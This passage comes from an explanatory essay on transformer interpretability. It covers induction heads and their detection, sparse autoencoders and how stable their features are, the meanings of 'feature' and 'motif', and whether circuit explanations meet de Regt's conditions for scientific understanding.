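|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | R | after K | 4 | 0.93 | 0.2 |
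| 3 | M | after R | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 4 | T | after M | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 5 | K | after T | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The last column shows what happens if a researcher removes the previous-token head. The induction head then has nothing to match, so all five scores are equal and R gets a share of 0.2. Because K occupies two of the five positions, the head would promote K more than R.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head changes the later head's keys (the K has nothing to do with the token in the example). In the two-layer model they examined most closely, two of the induction heads use a head that looks back over the last several tokens as well as a previous-token head. The textbook circuit, which includes only the previous-token head, is therefore a slight simplification even in a toy model. Their original diagram missed the additional head because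 of a bug in the code, which they later corrected.

### What follows from the mechanism

The matching rule doesn't depend on what K and R are, so an induction head should work even on text that makes no sense. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

If the example is changed to K R M K T K, the current token has two earlier copies, one followed by R and the other by T, so the simple mechanism should divide its attention about equally between R and T. If the last token is new to the text, no mark matches it. Elhage and colleagues report that the heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

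A specialist can also predict how the choice of ablation method will affect a result. Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to zero out a head. A full ablation lets everything after the head change. A pattern-preserving ablation makes all heads keep the shares they had in the intact model. In the example, a full ablation of the previous-token head cuts R's share from 0.93 to 0.2. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves it at 0.93, so the head appears to do nothing for induction, because it contributes only by changing another head's shares.

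The best-known prediction is that a one-layer attention-only model can't build this circuit, because the induction head reads information written by an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in such models. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this intuition into a theorem, using an argument about two people. Alice has a string of bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, say the 40th. They build a sequence that alternates Bob's tokens with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the 40th bit and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with a second question mark. A model that performs induction must output whatever followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

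Now suppose a one-layer model can do this. Each of its heads only computes a weighted average over positions, so Alice can work out her part of every average and send Bob those few numbers instead of the string. Bob adds his part and gets the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message must carry as much information as the whole string. The product of the number of heads, the length of the stream's list, and the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This is true whatever the model computes after the attention step, so adding an MLP there doesn't help. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a list of fixed length, and its precision has to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

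Strictly speaking, then, "a one-layer model can't do it" applies only to models of reasonable size. The quick argument reaches the right conclusion, but it took a proof to show how far that conclusion applies. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the model has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

Training experiments agree with the expected order of the layers. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a simplified test of induction, one-layer models failed. At training step 120, no head in the two-layer model behaved like a previous-token head or an induction head. By step 200, as the error dropped, the first layer's heads had become previous-token heads and the second layer's had become induction heads.

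### What researchers still have to measure

The match score of 4 was an assumption. In a text of 1,000 tokens, with all the other scores still at 0, the same score would give R only 5% of the attention, and R would need a score of about 9.5 to get back to 93%. The mechanism shows that R gets more attention than any other position, but how much more depends on the weights.

The K R M T K story also doesn't predict where the heads are, except that at least one layer must come before them. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- or six-layer models with MLPs. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them formed in the first half.

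Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well simple descriptions of attention heads account for their effects. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis describes how the group replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions, then calculated how much of the damage from removing each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, a rule that looks exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that looks only at exact matches and at the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The previous-token head therefore does almost exactly what its name suggests, but about a quarter of the induction head's useful effect lies outside the usual description, even in one of the simplest models that has one.

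### How researchers detect induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). The text is random because a head could otherwise pass by attending to words that plausibly fit, without using the repetition.

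The prefix-matching test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times with a start token in front. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens induction would pick. The copying test runs 25 random tokens, converts the head's output into changes in token scores, and calculates how much of the total increase goes to the token the head attends to. A separate score, measured on ordinary text, identifies previous-token heads. Each score is an average over ten examples.

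The scores form a continuum, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. The start token also matters, because it gives heads a token to attend to when nothing matches. Olsson and colleagues left it out of the copying test by mistake, and they warn that without it some heads that match prefixes in real text get misleadingly low scores. They also describe the tokens an induction head attends to as those "followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which is the wrong way round, since R comes after the earlier K. Someone who programmed the test from that sentence alone would measure the wrong thing, but the next sentence makes the intended meaning clear, and a reader who has the mechanism in mind will easily correct the mistake.

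People outside Anthropic could use the test straight away. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied it to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

Researchers can also check the weights directly. If a head copies, its OV circuit should tend to make each token raise its own score, which appears as positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching, though they caution that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. In small models, the behavioural scores agree well with these measurements. Weight analysis is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition. Two heads can therefore meet the definition but work differently. For example, Elhage and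 colleagues mention that some models store each token's position in the stream, and such a model could find the next token by a kind of arithmetic on positions.

### Heads that match loosely and copy whole words

A model often has several induction heads that look redundant. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some specialise in long matches and others in short ones. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) replaced the all-or-nothing match with a graded one. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and found that the heads combine evidence from exact and partial matches, with a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap. Softmax exponentiates scores, so if every matching token adds 2 to the score, a match of two tokens weighs e², or about 7.4, times as much as a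 match of one.

Induction can also work on units larger than tokens. The word "waxwing", for example, may be split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy such a word as a whole. They used activation patching at the position just before the word's second appearance and measured the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w" at that point, so a head that raises the probability of "ax" is probably copying the whole word. These heads usually attend to the last token of the word's earlier appearance, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

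Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads in turn. In Llama-2-7b, removing the heads that copy whole words made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still repeat nonsense. Removing the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either group of heads can produce the right answer. When they removed 32 token-copying heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. The results were similar in a third model, but the separation was less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

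Anthropic has also studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas study. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and a second sentence that stops at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". In the textbook account, the second "Aunt" would match the mark "after Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that the heads involved matched "Sally" as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the second property from the keys at "Sally", the model suggested generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches ran in parallel, one based on the token "Mary" and one on the idea of an aunt's or uncle's name.

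*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that early-layer induction heads in the same model often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after the earlier word "dream" and raises the probability of another line break. Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound at the end of a line, and its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

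Separating QK from OV therefore remains useful in a model far larger than the ones it was developed on, but specialists can no longer be certain what counts as a match. If they know that a head performs induction, they can still expect it to find something similar and copy what came next. They have to look inside the QK circuit to learn whether "similar" means the same token, a rhyme or a relative.

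### Where the picture breaks

A simple sum of contributions leaves out layer normalisation. Most transformers subtract the average of the stream's numbers, divide by their spread and apply learned weights each time a component reads the stream, and again before the final scoring. Elhage and colleagues could absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The spread depends on the entire stream, so removing one component changes how much all the others count.

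Suppose a head contributes 20 points to "Austin" before this division, everything else contributes 40, and the spread is 10. The score is 6, and the head supplies 2 of it. Without the head, the numbers vary less, and the spread might fall to 8.7. The remaining 40 points then contribute 4.6 instead of 4, so the score drops by 1.4 rather than the expected 2. In this example, normalisation makes up for 30% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports about the same average for real heads, measured on the tokens where those heads matter most.

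Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in prediction error. In the altered models, direct logit attribution gives a component's direct effect exactly. Removing normalisation did not significantly improve attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, so other things must also make its estimates inaccurate.

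Later layers can also take over a removed component's work, which is one reason ablation can mislead. A specialist can therefore calculate a head's direct contribution correctly and still be wrong about what will happen without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this compensation even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Kamath and colleagues suspect that it also occurs in the Aunt Sally case. They had to alter between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads to change the answer, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention.

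A head that passes the induction test may also do other things, since a test on narrow material shows only part of a head's behavior. Luger and colleagues studied a head that Anthropic had previously described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a wider range of text, it also linked the parts of long words and the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". Everything they had seen in the QK circuit suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, the head responded strongly only up to 1986. Studying the circuit had helped them correctly identify what the head does, but not predict this cutoff.

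MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, are a bigger gap. The original studies of the circuit left them out because Elhage and colleagues had made little progress on them. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs and more layers.

Finally, the architecture itself may change. Some newer designs, known as hyper-connections, replace the single residual stream with several. In the version that Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied, the update rule becomes

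new streams = mixing matrix × old streams + layer output, distributed over the streams

Each layer reads a blend of the streams, and the mixing matrix recombines what earlier layers wrote, so a specialist now has to track a contribution through every round of mixing. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. They trained a model with four streams, removed two at a time and then restored one of the pair. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair and on which stream they restored, so streams that look alike are not always interchangeable. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that models of this kind often mix their streams very little after an early stage and concentrate most of the signal in one of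 them. The single-stream picture may therefore describe these models better than their design suggests, but a specialist would have to check that for each model before relying on it.

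## What do "feature" and "motif" mean, and do specialists use them alike?

Every transformer has a known number of attention heads, so specialists who discuss the fifth head in layer 3 of a model mean the same weights. Features and motifs are not part of a network's design, so researchers have to find them, and they use both words in several senses. Lindsey and colleagues, whose Dallas diagram consists of features, write that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as their tools improve.

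### A direction, a property or a unit

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made features the basic unit of circuits research. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Their glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", or anything that gives one number per picture. In practice they used directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, for example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. A feature needn't mean anything under this definition, but Olah and colleagues call it "meaningful" if its number tracks something people can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

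Other writers use "feature" for the curve or the floppy ear itself. Since about 2023, many have also used it for a unit in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for directions automatically.

Williams and colleagues separate these senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that carries the information, and its content is what the information is about. On a road sign that warns of a bend, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend is the content. Directions and autoencoder units are vehicles, while curves and floppy ears are contents.

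The distinction separates the question of which contents a language model represents, such as whether it has information about the world or only about how words combine, from the question of what carries a given content, such as a single neuron or a direction across thousands of them. In the Dallas study, the Texas group contains several units, one of which responds to text about law and government in Texas. Specialists can correctly say that the model has one Texas feature if they mean the property, or several if they mean the units.

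It is harder to say what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues ask what would make an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and whether the answer lies in the inputs that activate it or in the behaviour it produces. Olah and colleagues examined both when they argued that certain neurons detect curves. They generated images that strongly activated the neurons, looked at photographs that did the same, and drew artificial curves at many angles. They also read the weights leading into the neurons, checked that later neurons used the curve neurons to detect circles and spirals, and built a working imitation by setting the weights by hand. Few features have been studied as thoroughly since then.

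### More features than neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to read because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

The usual explanation is superposition, an idea AI researchers had earlier described under other names. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent cars, dogs and boats. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cars, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction, adding the two products and replacing a negative sum with zero.

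| In the picture | Activations of the two neurons | Car reading | Dog reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| car, dog and boat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one object in the picture, the readings are perfect. With two, each is half as strong as it should be, and with three the signals cancel out, so superposition works well only if the features rarely occur together. Larger layers have room for far more features, because although a layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

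Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition arising between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so this can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing frees neurons for other purposes.

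### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can record a layer's activations, but they don't know which directions the network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that proposes a list of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe it in three steps:

1. **Encode.** From the activations h at one position, the autoencoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), with one number for each of its units. There are usually many more units than entries in h. The function σ turns negative values into zeros.
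2. **Keep few units active.** A common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Reconstruct.** Each unit has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's number and adds them up: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the original design, the penalty is the sum of the numbers in z, and α sets its weight. TopK needs no penalty because it limits the number of active units directly. After training, researchers label the units, as they did in the Dallas study. The substitute used in that study has a related design, but it reproduces the outputs of the MLPs instead of the activations it takes as input.

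The loss can favour units that don't match the network's own features. Suppose that cars and dogs often appear together in the car and dog example. To reconstruct (0.5, 0.87), separate car and dog units each need a value of 1, which adds 2α to the loss in the original design. A single unit pointing along (0.5, 0.87) also needs a value of 1, but adds only α. Training therefore favours a "car with dog" unit, even if the network's later layers always treat cars and dogs separately.

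### From gene networks to dog heads

The word "motif" comes from systems biology, where it normally means a pattern that is clearly more common in a network than in comparable random networks. In a cell, one gene often controls another both directly and through a third, an arrangement called a feed-forward loop. Each of the three links can activate or repress, which gives eight versions. According to Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, some of the eight are much more common than others in the bacterium *E. coli* and in yeast.

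A biologist can use a motif to infer something about a network that nobody has studied. For example, if the last gene in a loop needs both inputs, and the product of the middle gene takes time to build up, a brief signal won't switch the last gene on.

Olah and colleagues borrowed the term for any "recurring, abstract pattern" in circuits, and dropped the comparison with random networks. One of their motifs is "unioning over cases", which they found in the part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs' heads:

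1. Early neurons detect parts such as fur, eyes and snouts.
2. Two mirrored pathways combine the parts, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side.
3. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.
4. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

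A specialist who finds a neuron that responds to cars from either side can therefore look for separate left and right detectors in earlier layers. If they exist, removing one set should leave the response to the other direction mostly intact. But they may not exist, since the network with the dog circuit could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues were surprised that it didn't, and when they published their account of that circuit, they had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

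Another of their motifs, equivariance, allows a more exact prediction. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors for different angles, and the pattern of weights rotates with the angle. Someone who has seen one detector's weights can predict roughly what the others will look like.

### Motifs in language models

Lindsey and colleagues recognised a feed-forward loop in the Dallas diagram, formed by the path through Texas and the shortcut. The loop's biological function doesn't carry over, because activations pass through the layers only once and nothing builds up over time. The shape suggests only that the answer will lose some, but not all, of its support if one path fails. Such loops are also easy to find, because every component can receive the output of every earlier one. To know whether they are unusually common, one would need to compare the diagrams with random networks, as biologists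 do. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data and tools, lists a project by Michael J. Kenney that applies this kind of analysis to circuit diagrams.

The "default" circuits that Lindsey and colleagues describe are more informative about behaviour. When Claude 3.5 Haiku converses with a user, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for well-known people or questions suppress them. The model may therefore make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default features but the model lacks the facts to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this in a case where the model invented an answer when asked to name a paper by a particular researcher.

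Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a pattern called a "lookback", whose predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong. They studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a reference, such as "the second drink". One copy, the address, is stored alongside the information it refers to, which is called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is placed at the position where the model will need that information. An attention head there uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key to retrieve the payload.

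In one test, the original story listed beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". In another story, the correct answer was "tea", which was listed first. The researchers patched activations at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. The model should then output "tea" if those activations held the payload, or "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if they held only a pointer to the first drink. Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea", as predicted. Prakash and colleagues found two more lookbacks in the same task, one that links people to their drinks and one that handles who can see whom. Anyone who knows the pattern can look for the same three parts in other tasks and try the same patching test.

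Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the training data can determine which motif forms. They trained two-layer models on sequences of symbols from different sources, each with its own fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which. With few sources, the models memorised them, using a circuit they call encoder-pool-decoder, which summarises the whole sequence to identify its source and then retrieves that source's probabilities. With enough sources, the models developed induction heads instead. In the second layer, the encoder-pool-decoder circuit spreads its attention widely, while induction heads concentrate it on a few positions. Wide attention doesn't prove memorisation, though, because Gibson and colleagues also show that an encoder-pool-decoder circuit can handle new sources in some designs.

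Some researchers find that components play the same roles in different circuits. *S^3martCirc* (2026) points out that previous-token heads and "mover" heads, which carry information to where the model uses it, appear in the circuits for two quite different tasks. Recurrence across models is less certain. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and found them 52% to 82% similar in structure. It warns that calling any motif universal would require much broader evidence.

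"Motif" can thus refer to an arrangement of connections, an algorithm or a recurring job. Olah and colleagues also list superposition as a motif, although it is a way of storing features. This loose usage does little harm when the writer spells out the steps, as Prakash and colleagues do. But if a writer says only that a circuit contains a known motif, readers need to know which meaning is intended before they can tell what to expect from the circuit.

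### Do the same features come back?

When an autoencoder has more units, a general unit often splits into several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A single unit for Texas might become separate units for Texan law, cities and sport. General units can also develop gaps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) cite work in which a unit for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own unit. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between a coarse list of features and a fine one.

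Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each had 32,768 units and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair units across the two autoencoders so that average similarity was as high as possible. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, for both the encoder and the decoder weights. Two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to a right angle, so a cosine of 0.7 is unlikely to occur by chance.

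Only 42% of the units were shared between training runs, and in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, the figure was 30%. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run still had no match in any other. Many of these unmatched units had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that a specialist would consider genuine.

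Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each unit in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a unit whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a unit had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the units had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. The overlap may be higher partly because the test ignored the encoder, which made matching easier, and because the autoencoders had fewer units. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller autoencoders agree more.

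The design of the autoencoder matters a great deal:

| Type of autoencoder | Active units | Variation in activations reproduced | Units found in ≥95% of runs | Units found in ≤5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per unit | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reproduce the activations better have units that are less stable. More training helps, but about 8% of the TopK units were still unstable with ten times as much data as in the main experiment.

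The unstable units tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. The model also depends less on the unstable units. Because these are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable units still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

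They also trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. An automatic system still found labels that predicted well when many of the units would be active, but hardly any of the units reappeared from one training run to the next. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a unit reflects something the model learned, and a better check is to retrain the autoencoder and see whether the unit reappears.

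### One true list or several useful ones

Many specialists assume that a network has one correct set of features. Williams and colleagues quote a review that describes the field's goal as finding "the true, disentangled features". On this view, splitting and instability are faults in the tools. The comparison with the random network gives this view some support, because something in the trained model must make the same units recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable units aren't pure noise. They lie in much the same regions of activation space in every run, as if two people had drawn different axes on the same tabletop. In an artificial test with 100 known features, the 80 independent ones came back almost every time, but the other 20, which all lay in one plane, did so only about a quarter of the time. So a true list can exist without the autoencoder finding it. Gerasimov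 and colleagues also pooled units from several runs and kept the most stable, which gave them autoencoders with more stable units that reproduced the activations about as well.

But stability doesn't prove that the network uses a unit. The "car with dog" unit would probably reappear in every run, because it lowers the loss each time.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that there is a single list of directions to find. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. An autoencoder can represent the circle with a few units that together span its plane, or with many units that each cover a small part of it, such as one for Wednesday, so different random starts may give "different but equally valid decompositions". Bhalla and colleagues propose making the whole curve the basic unit, which would add another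 sense of "feature". The network may still have one true description, but their argument suggests that it won't be a list of directions.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. They note that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true division of an animal, and think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's units as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

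Recent studies divide networks in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons need no more active units than those built from autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of larger components, such as attention heads, use many of the same parts from one input to the next, while circuits made of neurons mostly don't. Larger components are therefore better for describing a whole task, and neurons may be better for changing the answer to one question. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey look for structure in the weights instead of the activations.

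This kind of pluralism still rules out bad decompositions, such as the well-labelled units from the random network, which explain nothing the network has learned to do. But it gives up the hope, recalled by Paulo and Belrose, that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. That check requires better tools if there is one true list of features, and can never be completed in that form if there are only lists suited to particular purposes. Under either view, a specialist who finds no unit for lying in one autoencoder has learned little, since another training run might produce one.

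## Do circuit explanations meet de Regt's conditions for understanding?

De Regt's criterion for understanding phenomena, CUP, requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. Whether a circuit explanation meets this criterion depends on the phenomenon. Induction heads explain fairly well how transformers repeat text they have already seen. Researchers also used them to explain how models pick up new tasks from a few examples, but experiments since 2025 have mostly counted against that explanation.

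### Is there a theory?

De Regt accepts the loose principles of psychology and sociology as theories, so circuit research doesn't need anything like Newton's laws to qualify. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that the field has much more than loose principles. He thinks it has had a paradigm from the start, in the historian Thomas Kuhn's sense of shared concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Circuit researchers inherited theirs from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple units. The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things and that several representations can overlap in the same neurons. Looking for the texts that most activate a unit follows Hubel and Wiesel, who used a similar method in 1959 to show that individual neurons in the brain specialise.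 Ablation resembles experiments that burn or cool parts of a brain.

In Kuhn's scheme, researchers work within a paradigm until too many unsolved problems accumulate, then begin to argue about their basic assumptions. Sharkey thinks this has happened twice in circuit research on a small scale. From about 2012, simply showing that image networks contain structure people can recognise counted as a contribution, until polysemantic neurons became an obstacle. Superposition and sparse autoencoders revived the work from 2022, but by 2025 they had led to another crisis. Autoencoders gave mixed results on practical tasks, and nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey hopes that decomposing the weights will supply one, defining a feature as whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. He calls his own post "vague and handwavy", and accepts that someone who sees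 the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm yet.

*mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes the opposite case, in which researchers may not have the concepts to make sense of their measurements. For example, they might find a unit that becomes more active when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. They might label it polysemantic, but a physicist would recognise that it responds to entropy, which rises in both cases.

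These positions are closer than their titles suggest, because a field can have a paradigm that isn't a good one. Circuit researchers' account of the architecture, with its running sum and its QK and OV circuits, is mathematics that holds for any transformer of the standard design, including one with random weights, so it can't by itself explain anything a model has learned. To explain behaviour, researchers have to add hypotheses about what training produced, for example that features are directions or that certain heads match and copy. Those hypotheses are less settled than the mathematics, and Barez and colleagues likewise describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

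The matching-and-copying account is enough of a theory for de Regt. It also meets the stricter condition that a theory should help its users explain cases nobody had in mind when it was written, since specialists have used it to make sense of attention heads that link rhymes or relatives.

### Which predictions count

CIT requires specialists to foresee a theory's consequences without exact calculation, and a right answer alone doesn't show that they can. A specialist who recites that induction heads copy repeated text has shown no more foresight than the student who memorised the gas rule. Reading an ablation result off a screen doesn't show foresight either. To count, a prediction must follow from the mechanism, give the direction of a change in a case the specialist hasn't seen, and be falsifiable. For example, a specialist could predict that an induction head will lose its target if someone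 removes the previous-token head.

Kästner and Crook (2024) give another example in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can see, without calculating, that a written label might override the object, though they would still have to measure how often it does.

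Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, use CIT as a practical test of whether scientists can apply an idea in new situations without running the whole computation. If a computer discovered the best battery material yet, chemists would not have gained understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere. For the same reason, Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, an oracle. Applied to circuits, the test implies that when software traces a circuit and draws the diagram, a specialist gains understanding only if the diagram helps them reason about prompts the software hasn't yet processed.

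By this test, specialists find the theory of induction heads intelligible, even though they sometimes guess wrong about details. But Thompson (2021) notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that someone can fully understand and use an incorrect theory.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model should continue with "Cairo". The other measure uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3.0, and 10% gives about 2.3. A model that uses context well should have a lower loss late in a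 text than near the beginning.

Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it is more general, and compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The heads would do this through looser matching, in which an earlier token only has to resemble the current one.

Their most striking evidence came from early in training, when the training loss curve showed a bump, the models became much better at using context, and induction heads formed, all within a short period. This happened in models of every size with more than one layer. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced the difference in loss between tokens early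 and late in the context. The study included more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. Some heads that copied literally also did more abstract things, and many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggested that the mechanism was the same.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They called their overall case preliminary and indirect. Later work didn't always repeat these caveats. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes induction heads as the prevailing explanation of few-shot learning.

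### A different set of heads

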